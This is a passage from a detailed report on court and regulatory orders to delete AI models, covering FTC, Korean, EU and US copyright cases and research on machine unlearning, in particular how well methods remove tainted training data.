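The most recent orders on the two scholars' lists, against the location data companies Mobilewalla and Gravy Analytics, are dated 13 January 2025. President Trump took office a week later. On 23 January he signed an executive order on AI that told federal agencies to review their actions under the previous administration's AI order and, if necessary, revise or rescind them, according to DiResta's *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (2026).

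In December 2025 the FTC set aside an order against Rytr, which offered an AI writing tool. JD Supra's *FTC Reopens and Vacates Prior Order Against AI Writing Tool Provider* explains that the agency accused Rytr in 2024 of giving other people the means to post fake reviews, and barred it from offering any AI service that could write reviews. The order restricted a product because of how others might use it, but didn't require deletion.

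Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* concludes that the agency will now want evidence of harm to consumers before it calls a practice unfair. The Rite Aid case might still meet that standard, because the agency could cite shoppers whom staff had wrongly stopped. A company that had skipped its tests but hadn't yet hurt anyone would be much harder to pursue.

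Hughes and Whitford (2026) suggested in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* that the agency might abandon the deletion of data and algorithms as a remedy. Mark Meador, a current commissioner, said in March 2026 that people see such deletion as among "the more extreme measures". He did not rule it out, saying that "all options are definitely on the table" but that a remedy had to solve the problem.

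Several cases since then have ended with other remedies. In June 2026, after a breach exposed the details of more than 10.1 million students, the agency ordered an education technology company to delete data it didn't need, according to Mealey's *FTC Orders Education Tech Company To Strengthen Security After Student Data Breach* (2026). That case was about poor security, so there was no obvious model to delete. In August the FTC (2026) finalised settlements totalling $930,000 with Cox Media Group and two other firms over false claims about an AI marketing service.

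The agency has also warned companies against some changes to their models. Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly* describes a policy proposed in July 2026, under which companies that "alter or steer" a model's outputs to comply with state AI laws could face federal action for deceiving consumers. A developer whose tests revealed a bias might therefore worry about the legal risk of both correcting it and leaving it alone.

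The older orders generally remain in force, and Everalbum's lasts at least 20 years. A later commission could start ordering deletion again, and a company that trains a model today may still be using it then. But the immediate threat of a deletion order from the FTC is clearly weaker than it was in 2024.

### Requests from states and private claimants

Texas sued Meta in 2022, accusing it of running face recognition without users' consent on photographs they had uploaded to Facebook. The state asked the court to order the destruction of any algorithm "trained or improved" with the results. Meta settled in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, and Lee notes that the settlement did not include deletion. The request may have helped Texas negotiate a higher payment, but nobody outside the talks can know whether it did.

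Private claimants have gone further than the FTC did in the Rite Aid case. A mother who blamed a Character.AI chatbot for her son's suicide asked for deletion because, she argued, the company had trained its models on his private conversations and the chatbot was dangerous to use. The second argument would justify deletion even if all the training data were lawful. Copyright owners and regulators abroad have also asked for deletion.

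### Whether companies keep better records

Nobody seems to have measured whether the orders led companies to keep better records of their data or test their models more carefully, so the evidence is mostly advice and prediction. In 2022 Gesser and colleagues advised companies to record what data they used to train important models, check the rights to data in models they bought from others, and prepare to replace a model within 90 days. This advice shows that some lawyers took the threat seriously, but it doesn't show whether their clients did.

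Winters, then at a privacy advocacy group, told CyberScoop in 2023 that deletion forces companies to track their data. If a company can't show which models it trained on unlawful data, he said, the agency is likely to make it delete too many models rather than too few. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals was more cautious, noting that developers don't design AI systems to be rolled back.

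Whether Winters's prediction holds depends on what a regulator does when records are missing. Suppose a company has five models worth $10 million each and trained one of them on unlawful data. The FTC has a 10% chance of proving this without good records and a 40% chance with them, but good records would also show that the other four models were trained lawfully. With records, the company's average loss is $4 million (40% of $10 million). If the agency would respond to missing records by ordering all five models deleted, the average loss without records is $5 million (10% of $50 million), and the company is better off keeping them. If the agency would delete only the model it could prove was trained on unlawful data, the average loss without records falls to $1 million (10% of $10 million), and the company is better off knowing as little as possible about its data.

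The same is true of testing. If a regulator acts only on proven errors, a company may prefer not to look for them. The company has more reason to test its model if the regulator presumes that an untested model would have failed.

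## Model deletion in Korea, European data protection and copyright suits

On 22 January 2025, nine days after the FTC's most recent deletion orders, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered Alipay Singapore to destroy a model that predicted whether people could pay for their purchases. A month earlier, Europe's data protection authorities had agreed that they could also order a company to erase an AI model, but only if doing so was proportionate. In the United States, copyright owners have asked judges to order the destruction of language models trained on their work, but they can drop that demand in return for money.

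### A payment score built without consent

KakaoPay runs a Korean payment app that customers can link to an Apple account. Apple wanted to know whether a customer was likely to have enough money for App Store purchases, so it used Alipay to calculate a "non-sufficient funds" (NSF) score for each one.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC, 2025) found that KakaoPay sent Alipay data on about 16 million users in three batches between April and July 2018 so that Alipay could build the model. The data included scrambled phone numbers and email addresses, account balances, and the number of payments and transfers each person made in the past seven days. From June 2019 to May 2024, KakaoPay sent new data every day, eventually covering about 40 million people, and Alipay used it to calculate scores and update the model. KakaoPay had not obtained proper consent for any of this. Less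 than 20% of the people whose data it sent used iPhones.

The regulator fined KakaoPay 5.97 billion won ($4.16 million) for sending the data, and Apple about 2.4 billion won ($1.68 million) for not telling customers that Alipay was handling their information. It announced no fine for Alipay, which only had to destroy the model. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* says that a 2021 case against Scatter Lab had already confirmed that Korean privacy law covers AI training data, and that the Alipay order "brought teeth".

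The order was a data-based deletion, like most of the FTC's. The hardest question those orders raise did not come up, because the regulator described no lawful data that might have contributed to the model. Wilf-Townsend's proportionality test would probably have led to the same result. But Alipay had to delete the model because another company, KakaoPay, had failed to ask for consent.

KakaoPay challenged its sanctions in court, arguing that Alipay was its contractor and that the transfers were therefore ordinary outsourcing. The Seoul Administrative Court rejected this argument in June 2026. Sung (2026), in *Customer Data Leaked from Alipay*, reports that users had agreed to let KakaoPay use their data for identification, authentication and billing, but the court held that this consent did not cover NSF scores. According to Asia Business Daily's *Fintech Industry on Alert After Kakao Pay's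 Defeat*, the court saw Alipay as Apple's contractor, so KakaoPay had in effect given its customers' data to Apple.

*Court Ruling Not Yet Finalized* (Kang, 2026) explains that the regulator treated the raw data and the scores as legally the same information, even though Apple received only the scores. A company therefore couldn't avoid the consent rules by first having a model turn the data into a score. KakaoPay has appealed. If a higher court decides that the transfers were lawful outsourcing, the regulator will find it much harder to defend the order against Alipay, which rests on the same breach.

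Neither Alipay nor the regulator appears to have said publicly whether the model still exists. In its announcement, the regulator gave no deadline for destroying the model and didn't explain how anyone would check.

### What the fines and the model were worth

Nobody has published a value for the model, but the regulator's figures allow a rough comparison. The fines on KakaoPay and Apple totaled about 8.4 billion won ($5.8 million). At most 8 million of the 40 million people had iPhones, and the daily transfers lasted almost five years. The fines therefore equal about 210 won, or 15 US cents, per iPhone user per year. If the scores saved Apple more than that in failed payments, the scores were worth more than the fines.

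Korea's financial regulator has since notified KakaoPay of a second penalty over the same transfers. The penalty is about 13 billion won, according to MLex's *KakaoPay hit with fresh $8.9m penalty in South Korea*. Including it raises the figure to about 37 cents per iPhone user per year. That is still small, but KakaoPay faces most of the penalties and may have earned little from the scores itself. Kang reports that the police are also investigating.

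These figures concern what the model had already earned, but the order against Alipay could only destroy the model's future value, which was probably low by January 2025. KakaoPay had stopped the daily transfers eight months earlier, and a score based on someone's balance and last seven days of payments quickly goes out of date. Alipay might still have used the model to develop scores for other payment apps. Apple apparently didn't need it for other Korean payment methods, since KakaoPay was the only one that used Alipay's scoring system.

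The larger effect may be on other companies. Banks and payment firms often send customer data to outside specialists that run fraud detection or credit models, and Kang describes industry fears that regulators will now treat this as disclosure to a third party. Firms therefore have a reason to check whose purposes a model serves before supplying data for it. But that reason comes mainly from the fines and the ruling on consent, which would apply even if Alipay had kept its model.

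### Where European law stops the taint

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national authorities that enforce the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In September 2024, the Irish authority asked the board whether a company could keep using an AI model built from unlawfully processed personal data. The board replied that December in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which sets out three scenarios.

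The FTC's orders depend on whether any unlawful data went into a model. European authorities also consider whether the model still contains personal data. A model counts as anonymous only if the chance that someone could extract personal data about the people in its training set, or obtain it by querying the model, is insignificant. Authorities must consider every method that someone is reasonably likely to use.

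Suppose a software firm has two million CVs that it has no legal basis to use, and it trains a model on them to screen job applicants. The model's weights retain some people's employment histories. In the EDPB's first scenario, the same firm offers the screening service. It is then the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data, in both training and running the model.

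The original breach can make the firm's later use of the data unlawful, but it doesn't always. If an authority orders the firm to delete the personal data, the firm can't keep using it in the service. Without such an order, the authority has to decide case by case. Many AI developers rely on "legitimate interest", which lets an organisation use data without consent if people's rights don't outweigh its reasons. The earlier breach would count against the firm when those are weighed, partly because people who wrote CVs for one employer wouldn't expect to find them in another company's product.

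In the second scenario, a retailer acquires the model and uses it to hire staff. The retailer is also a controller and has to show that its own use is lawful. The EDPB tells authorities to consider whether the retailer made an "appropriate assessment" of how the developer built the model.

At a minimum, the retailer should ask where the data came from, whether it originated in a data breach, and whether a court or authority has already ruled against the developer. The more harm using the model could do to the people in the training data, the more thoroughly the retailer should investigate. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems declare that they comply with data protection law, and authorities may take this declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive proof of compliance. The retailer should also consider whether filters or access limits prevent the model from revealing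 the CVs.

This duty comes close to making a retailer's continued use of a model depend on a pre-deployment assessment. A retailer that never asked about the data would have trouble defending its use of the model, so it can't protect itself by staying ignorant. A careful check may help it, much as good faith helps American police who rely on a defective warrant. However, the opinion doesn't guarantee that a retailer with a good assessment can keep a tainted model, or state that a missing assessment voids the hiring decisions. A retailer might still prefer a shallow check that finds nothing to a thorough one that forces it to give up the model.

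In the third scenario, the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it. The GDPR then doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier breach shouldn't affect its use. New applicants' CVs would still be personal data, but the retailer's handling of them would be judged separately.

The developer could therefore keep much of what it gained from the two million CVs, whereas the American argument is that companies should forfeit any algorithm they built with illegally collected data. In Europe, a company might be allowed to keep a face recognition model like Everalbum's if nobody could recover information about the people in its training photographs. The European rule encourages developers to build models that don't memorise personal details, which protects the people concerned better than deleting a harmless model would. It also gives developers a strong reason to exaggerate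 how anonymous their models are, so the EDPB tells authorities to check the evidence rather than accept a bare claim.

Anonymising a model doesn't protect the developer from penalties for the original breach. Authorities can still take corrective measures over the training, and the general list of those measures includes erasing the model. But erasing a model that anyone else could lawfully run would be hard to justify, so a fine seems more likely.

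### When erasing a model is proportionate

The EDPB treats erasing a model as one of the last measures to consider. An authority can fine the developer, temporarily restrict the processing or order it to erase only the unlawful part of the dataset. If partial erasure isn't possible, the authority may order the developer to erase the whole dataset, the model or both, provided this is proportionate. It should consider how serious the breach was, the risks to people, how much personal data was involved, and whether the measure is technically and financially feasible. It may also consider whether the developer could repair the damage by retraining.

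Suppose the firm had used only 20,000 of the two million CVs unlawfully and retraining would cost €3 million. The authority could order the firm to remove those CVs and retrain, or perhaps accept an attempt to make the existing model "unlearn" them. If the firm had used all two million unlawfully, it would have nothing left to retrain on, and erasing the model would be much easier to justify. Erasure would be easier still to justify if the model revealed applicants' health problems to anyone who asked.

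This approach avoids the harsh results of the FTC's standard wording. But because authorities consider financial feasibility, a developer might conclude that its model is safer from deletion the more expensive it is to rebuild. A developer that had mixed the unlawful CVs into a huge dataset without recording which ones they were might make the same argument. Under the opinion, however, authorities can order the whole dataset erased if the developer can't erase the unlawful part, so poor records could also hurt a developer.

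National law can be stricter. The EDPB points to an Italian provision that bars anyone from using personal data processed in breach of data protection rules. This resembles an exclusionary rule for data, although the provision doesn't mention models.

The opinion covers only developers that lacked a legal basis for using the data. It leaves out other breaches, such as failing to tell people what the data was for. Its three scenarios therefore don't cover a company that had a valid legal basis but skipped its data protection impact assessment, even though that breach is the most relevant to honest assessment.

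### Destroying infringing copies

The US Copyright Act has its own voiding remedy in 17 U.S.C. § 503, which allows a court to impound infringing copies while a case is under way. In its final judgment, the court may order the destruction or other reasonable disposal of copies made or used in breach of copyright, along with the plates, moulds, master recordings and other articles that could reproduce them.

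Congress wrote section 503 for objects like counterfeit records and the equipment that pressed them. A copyright owner who wants a court to order a trained model destroyed under that section has two main arguments. The first is that the weights are themselves a copy, because they store the work in a form from which someone can retrieve it. The second is that the model is an article for making copies, like a mould. Both arguments are much stronger if the model can reproduce long passages of the work.

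The New York Times made this kind of request when it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, asking the court to order the destruction of all GPT and other language models and training sets that incorporated its articles. The complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages almost word for word. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated prompts to get these results. The dispute affects the remedy as well as liability, since a model that rarely reproduces articles is harder to compare to a mould for making copies. A filter that blocked the copied passages might also persuade a judge that destroying the model was unnecessary.

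Section 503 doesn't clearly cover everything that results from an infringement. If a cook learns recipes from a pirated book, a court can order the destruction of the book but not the meals. Unlike the FTC, a copyright owner has to show that the model fits one of the categories in the statute. An owner can also ask for an injunction against further infringement, which could force a developer to stop using a model without having to destroy it.

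### Bartz v. Anthropic

The largest copyright settlement over AI so far left the developer's models intact. The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training AI on copyrighted books was lawful but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books from pirate websites, AP (2026) reports. Because the wrongful acquisition did not make the training unlawful, the ruling greatly weakened any threat to the models before the two sides settled.

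Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the deal on 20 July 2026 in its *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement covers 482,460 works and pays about $3,000 for each before costs, four times the usual statutory minimum of $750. According to the notice to authors, a court could award as much as $150,000 per work. Damages for the listed works would have totaled about $362 million at the minimum and more than $72 billion at the maximum. The settlement was based on this range, and the court's reasons for approving it don't depend on Claude's value.

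Anthropic also has to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies made from them. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* gives the deadline as 30 days after final judgment and says that Anthropic must certify the destruction in writing. The settlement exempts material that the law requires Anthropic to preserve. This exemption could matter because about 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement have filed their own lawsuits, and the files may be evidence in them. Nobody appears to have confirmed publicly that the files have been destroyed.

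The settlement did not require Anthropic to delete a model. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval Anthropic Copyright Settlement*, Anthropic stated that it had not used any part of the two datasets to train a commercially released language model, although some news reports say the case was about training Claude on pirated books. If Anthropic's statement is true, even the FTC's strict origin test would not have applied to its commercial models because of these files. No trial will test Anthropic's account, because the case settled.

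Under the settlement, authors gave up claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed works and its past training on them. They kept claims about what its models produce and about anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. An author whose book Claude reproduced could still sue and ask for the model's destruction. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal set no precedent for the rest of the industry.

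Anthropic is paying in four instalments, the last due in 2027. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that law firms filed two appeals over fees in August, and a copyright owner filed a third over the size of the payments and the exclusion of books without a registered copyright. The third appeal could delay payment.

The $1.5 billion settlement is a substantial penalty for piracy. Suppose Anthropic took five million books and could have bought each one for $20. The settlement would then be $300 a book, or 15 times the price. Buying the books would cost less on average than pirating them if the chance of having to pay such a settlement was above about 7%. A financial penalty can therefore deter a breach if the lawful alternative is cheap and the damages are large, even if the company keeps everything it built.

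### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Two months after the court approved the Bartz settlement, a US appeals court ruled that one company's AI training was not fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* calls it the first US appellate ruling on the question.

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database of court decisions. Its editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a competing search engine that answered questions in ordinary language. It hired a company to write roughly 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and several passages from court decisions, with each passage labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The writers used thousands of headnotes to frame the questions. Ross's program learned from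 the memos which passages answered a question well.

Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld a ruling that Ross had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*. The headnotes were original enough to protect, and Ross had used them for a very similar purpose to build a direct competitor. Alsup had reached the opposite conclusion about training chatbots on books. The two rulings are compatible because Ross's program was not generative and Ross openly wanted to replace the product it had copied. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect claimants in other AI cases to test the reasoning almost immediately.

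The appeal was about originality and fair use, so the court did not choose a remedy. The case can now continue in the trial court, which had left disputes about the originality of other headnotes for trial, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides That Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. Damages, an injunction and destruction under section 503 all remain possible.

Destroying the training memos would be straightforward, because their questions copied the headnotes. It would be harder to call the trained program a copy of the headnotes or a machine for reproducing them, because it returned only passages from court decisions, which nobody owns. If each memo used one headnote, the 2,243 headnotes account for about 9% of the training memos, although the trial could raise that share. Thomson Reuters could therefore win on infringement without getting the program deleted.

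Thomson Reuters may have little reason to seek a deletion order, since Ross has gone out of business and the order would do it almost no harm, as was true of Cambridge Analytica. But the ruling gives other copyright owners an appeals court decision that training itself can infringe, which the Bartz plaintiffs lacked. A developer with a valuable model will have to take these owners' requests for destruction more seriously.

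### The price of dropping a deletion request

A copyright owner usually gains little from having a model destroyed, beyond removing a competitor, while the developer may lose a great deal. Both can therefore do better by agreeing on a payment instead.

Suppose a publisher expects to win $20 million in damages and has a 5% chance of also getting an order to delete the model, which would cost the developer $1 billion. Leaving legal costs aside, the developer expects to lose $70 million at trial ($20 million plus 5% of $1 billion). The publisher gains nothing from the deletion, so it should accept any offer above $20 million. If they settle at the midpoint, the developer keeps the model and pays $45 million, which is $25 million more than it would pay without the threat of deletion.

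That extra payment works like a fine, except that the two sides set it by bargaining. Like the loss from a deletion order, it rises with the value of the model and falls if the developer could easily replace it. In the earlier example of a company that could train a lawful substitute, deletion would cost only $11 million, so the same 5% threat adds less than $300,000.

The threat of deletion is also weaker if the publisher can accept money to drop it. A developer that cares only about its average loss will never pay more than it expects to lose at trial. In the example, it pays $45 million to avoid an expected loss of $70 million. A cautious developer might pay more than $70 million to avoid any risk of losing its main product, but the publisher could still take the money and leave a harmful model in use.

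Bartz is weak evidence of how much a deletion threat is worth, because Alsup had already found the training lawful and the possible damages were very large. Texas's $1.4 billion settlement with Meta, which left out the deletion the state had asked for, is closer to the example. It also shows that public authorities can give up deletion for money, so a law that relies on deletion to protect the public may need to limit such deals.

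A payment can still be better for the people whose rights a company violated. Authors and publishers will share most of Anthropic's $1.5 billion, while the Korean regulator announced no compensation for the 40 million people whose data KakaoPay sent to Alipay. The settlement is less useful to anyone who wants to know how a developer built its models. The two sides in Bartz exchanged extensive evidence before they settled, but much of it may never become public. A developer whose records would show that it trained a valuable model on unlawful data has a reason to settle before a trial makes those records public.

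## Removing tainted data from a trained model

If a developer could remove what unlawful data contributed to a model and keep the rest, a regulator wouldn't have to choose between destroying a valuable model and letting the developer keep it unchanged. European authorities can already order a developer to erase part of a dataset and retrain. But retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper methods, called machine unlearning.

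In 2020 the UK's data protection regulator warned in draft guidance that erasing someone's data "may not be possible without re-training the model" or deleting it (quoted in Gupta, Jung and colleagues, *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, 2021). The best erasure methods have improved a good deal since then, but researchers have also made the tests harder, and most methods still fail them.

### The model that never had the data

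Each training record slightly changes many of a model's weights, and each weight reflects many records, so a company can't delete a record from a model the way it deletes a row from a database. Researchers therefore define removal by comparing the model with one trained without the data.

Suppose the software firm from the earlier example trained its hiring model on two million CVs and must remove 20,000 of them. The full dataset is S, the 20,000 CVs are F (the "forget set"), and the other 1.98 million are R. The firm's training method is A, so A(S) is the model it has now and A(R) is a model trained without the 20,000 CVs. The unlearning method, U, takes the existing model and the forget set and produces the model U(A(S), F).

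Training involves chance, for instance in the order the program processes the CVs, so two runs on the same data give two different models. Unlearning is therefore defined as exact if U(A(S), F) is just as likely as A(R) to produce each possible model.

Approximate unlearning allows a small difference. Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute-to-Delete*, give the usual definition. A method achieves (ε, δ)-unlearning if, for every forget set F and every set O of possible models,

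Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(R) ∈ O] + δ

and

Pr[A(R) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[U(A(S), F) ∈ O] + δ.

O could be all the models that complete one applicant's phone number correctly. The number e is about 2.718, ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ is a small extra allowance. If both ε and δ are zero, the unlearning is exact.

Suppose a model trained without the applicant's CV has a 2% chance of completing her phone number correctly. With ε at 0.1 and δ at 0.001, the unlearned model's chance is at most 2.3%. With ε at 3, it can be as high as 40%. A regulator that accepts a promise of "approximate" unlearning therefore needs to know ε. The second condition matters too, because a method could hide the phone number by wrecking the model, which would then be very unlike a properly retrained one.

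Georgiev and colleagues think large neural networks probably can't fully meet this definition. Checking it directly would also mean comparing probabilities over millions or billions of weights, so most researchers compare the models' outputs instead.

### Retraining one piece at a time

The best-known exact method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training, which Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Machine Unlearning*.

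Suppose a developer randomly divides a million records into 20 shards of 50,000 and trains a separate model on each. The models exchange no information, so a record can affect only the model for its own shard. The developer also divides each shard into ten slices. It trains the shard's model on the first slice and saves a copy, then adds the second slice, trains further and saves another copy, and so on. The finished system combines the predictions of all 20 models by majority vote or averaging.

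To remove one record, the developer looks up its shard and slice, goes back to the copy of that shard's model saved before adding the slice, and retrains from there without the record. The other 19 models don't need retraining.

Without slices, the developer would have to retrain on the shard's other 49,999 records, about 5% of the data. With R slices, the developer repeats on average 2/3 + 1/(3R) of the shard's training. For ten slices, that is 70% of the shard's training, or 3.5% of the whole system's. If the record is in the last slice, the developer repeats only 0.9% of the whole system's training.

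The saving disappears if the developer has to remove a tenth of the records and they are spread at random. With N records, n shards and K records to remove at once, the expected number of records to retrain on, ignoring slices, is

N × [1 − (1 − 1/n)^K] − K.

The term (1 − 1/n)^K is the chance that a given shard contains none of the removed records. When K is 100,000, that chance is practically zero, so the developer has to retrain on all 900,000 remaining records. Slices don't help, because the first slice of every shard almost certainly contains a record to remove. Even removing 14 random records out of the million means retraining on about half of the data, and removing 60 means about 95%.

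If the unlawful tenth instead came from one supplier, and the developer had put it in two shards that held nothing else, the developer could discard the two models trained on those shards and retrain nothing. SISA therefore gives developers a reason to record where their data came from and to keep doubtful sources apart.

Splitting the data also makes a system less accurate, because each model learns from less of it. Bourtoule and colleagues found that using more than 20 shards lowered accuracy on simple tasks by over five percentage points. On ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million images in 1,000 categories, an ordinary model had the right answer among its top five guesses 92.87% of the time. SISA lowered this by an average of 16 points with voting and by about 12 points with averaged predictions. Slicing did not reduce accuracy, but the developer has to store all the saved copies.

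A developer also has to choose SISA before it starts training, so a regulator can't order it for a model that already exists.

Gupta and colleagues found that SISA's guarantee can fail when deletion requests depend on what the model has revealed. Suppose one shard's model exposes personal details, and the people whose data is in that shard ask for deletion. Their requests then depend on how the data was randomly split, and the updated system no longer resembles one trained from scratch without their data. Gupta and colleagues demonstrated this failure on three collections of small images and proved that a developer can restore a guarantee by adding enough random noise to the predictions it publishes. Regulators should expect this problem to arise, because they often act after somebody has discovered what a model reveals.

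### Adjusting the finished model

Approximate methods start from the existing weights. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's error on each example. Gradient ascent instead adjusts them to increase the loss on the forget set, the data to be removed. Most versions also keep training on some of the other data to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

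Many tests include two unlearning methods, negative preference optimisation (NPO) and representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). NPO treats the text to be removed as a rejected answer and trains the model to be less likely to produce it than the original model was. RMU disrupts the model's internal signals when it processes the unwanted material.

Georgiev and colleagues call a basic difficulty with gradient ascent the "missing targets" problem. Suppose the hiring model has a loss of 0.1 on each of two CVs. If the firm had never used them, the loss might have been 2.0 on the first, which describes an unusual career, and 0.3 on the second, which resembles thousands of others. The developer should stop raising the losses at those values but doesn't know them. If it raises both losses to 2.0, the second CV will stand out as one that somebody tried to remove.

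Influence estimates can predict the missing values. The developer estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output and subtracts the contributions of the forget set. If the model gives the right category a score of 4.0, and two removed images contributed 1.2 and 0.5, the predicted score without them is 2.3. For simple models such as linear regression, researchers can also use influence estimates to correct the weights in a single step, add random noise to hide any remaining influence of the removed data, and prove that the result is close to what retraining would produce.

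Georgiev and colleagues propose datamodel matching, which applies influence estimates to neural networks. The method predicts what a model retrained without the tainted data would output for that data and for a small sample of the other data, then trains the existing model to produce those outputs. Because each example has its own target, extra training rarely overshoots it.

The researchers tested this on two sets of images, CIFAR-10 and part of ImageNet. Training the existing model on a retrained model's real outputs came close to matching full retraining, with less than 5% of the computing. Using predictions of those outputs worked nearly as well. Several older methods did worse overall than leaving the model unchanged.

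The 5% figure leaves out the computing needed to estimate influence, which a developer does once and can reuse for many requests. The researchers estimated it by training between 1,000 and 40,000 models on random parts of the data, which would take too much computing with a large language model. A shortcut needed a thousandth of the computing but gave worse results.

A model may retain traces of the removed data even if its outputs match those of a model retrained without that data. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) compared unlearned image classifiers with a group of retrained ones. Unlearning methods that seemed successful based on the models' outputs often produced models that still differed internally from the retrained group.

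### Tests on language models

Researchers can measure removal properly only if they know what the model would have been like without the data. *Hubble* (2025) is a set of language models built for this purpose. Some were trained on ordinary text alone, and others on the same text plus book passages and biographies, some of which were repeated 256 times. The paper tries to remove half of the most repeated texts from a model with eight billion weights while keeping the other half.

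None of the three methods tested, including RMU, produced a model equivalent to one that had never seen the added texts. All three moved the model closer to that target, but they also damaged its knowledge of neighbouring texts that it was supposed to keep. If a court ordered a developer to remove one publisher's books from a model, the model might therefore also become worse at reproducing facts from other publishers' books.

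*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that did much better on the same models. It makes only the most informative words in each text, such as names and dates, less likely and leaves the predictions for ordinary words alone. The first two columns below come from the Hubble biographies. An overlap of 1 means the model continued a removed biography word for word. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam. The last column shows how much the average probability of a correct answer rose after brief further training on a tenth of the removed questions, which come from TOFU, a set of questions about invented authors.

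| Model | Overlap with removed biographies | MMLU score | Rise after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.000 | 0.501 | – |
| Trained without the data | 0.119 | 0.515 | +0.05 |
| SHRED | 0.113 | 0.512 | +0.15 |
| NPO | 0.964 | 0.503 | +0.47 |
| RMU | 0.850 | 0.509 | +0.67 |

On the biographies, SHRED's results nearly matched those of a model trained without them, while NPO and RMU barely removed anything. But a general exam can't show whether SHRED preserved the neighbouring biographies. On another test, with news articles, SHRED reduced word-for-word overlap to the level of a retrained model, but its score on related articles it should have kept fell from 0.552 to 0.389, compared with 0.550 for the retrained model.

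The last column matters because developers often update their models. Even a model that had never seen the TOFU questions improved by 0.05, because the further training taught it something new. SHRED's larger rise suggests that a trace of the old material remained. NPO and RMU had appeared to remove nearly everything before the further training, but most of the material must still have been in the weights.

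Repeated removal requests further reduce a model's general performance. After three rounds, the score had fallen by 0.08 with SHRED and by about 0.15 with either NPO or RMU.

Personal records can survive in a model even when its answers suggest they are gone. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on the birth years, blood types, postcodes and social insurance numbers of 400 invented people. They then tried to remove some of the records with five methods that train the model further. After one of these methods, the model usually answered questions about postcodes with nonsense. But with full access to the model, the researchers could still recover up to 97% of the postcodes, and they expect better techniques would recover more.

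Facts linked to a removed subject are also hard to remove. *ShadowBench* (2026) tested three methods, including NPO, on two models with about eight billion weights each. After unlearning, Qwen3-8B still answered between 58% and 69% of the indirect questions correctly, compared with 100% before. Llama-3-8B fell to 40% or less, but its accuracy on control questions also dropped from 100% to between 37% and 52%, so the methods had mostly made the model worse overall.

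Easier tests can hide such failures. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) found that a model can stop answering certain forms of a question while retaining the underlying knowledge, so common tests may substantially overestimate how much it has forgotten. Every method tested in the paper looked worse when the range of questions was wider. *Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2026) adds that existing tests often leave out harmless questions close to the removed subject, where collateral damage is most likely.

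Unlearning methods can cause damage unrelated to the data being removed. *SALMUBench* (2026) tested nine methods on models that connect images with text. It also applied unlearning methods to a model that had never seen the sensitive data, and that model still became significantly worse. A developer that used such a method could damage its model without removing any of the tainted data.

### Reserving part of a model in advance

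Removal seems to last longer if the developer prepares for it during training. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and reserved a small share of its weights for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved weights, which the researchers set to zero after training.

This made training on other subjects about 6% slower. Restoring the model's knowledge of biology to its normal level then took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million after RMU. A model trained without any articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment also needed 92 million, so the reserved weights seem to have held nearly everything the model had learned about biology.

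A related technique worked less well in *Memorization Sinks* (2025). A model that stored repeated texts in reserved weights performed worse than an ordinary model even before anyone removed those weights, and removing them did more harm the longer the model had trained. Shilov and colleagues say that blocking different updates does less damage, but their model was tiny by current standards.

A developer also has to decide in advance what it might need to remove. That may be practical for one doubtful supplier, but not for two million people who might each ask for deletion. Shilov and colleagues removed a subject rather than a supplier's records. A supplier's records may cover the same subjects as everyone else's.

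### Removal, suppression and legal duties

Even perfect removal wouldn't settle whether a developer had obeyed the law. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue that people use "unlearning" for two different aims: removing the effect of training data from a model and suppressing unwanted outputs. People often assume that achieving either aim will also meet a legal duty.

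A developer can filter a model's outputs without removing any data from the model. For example, a filter might block a person's phone number from a chatbot's answers, but the number may still be in the weights, and anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the filter. A filter therefore doesn't satisfy a law that requires the developer to remove the data.

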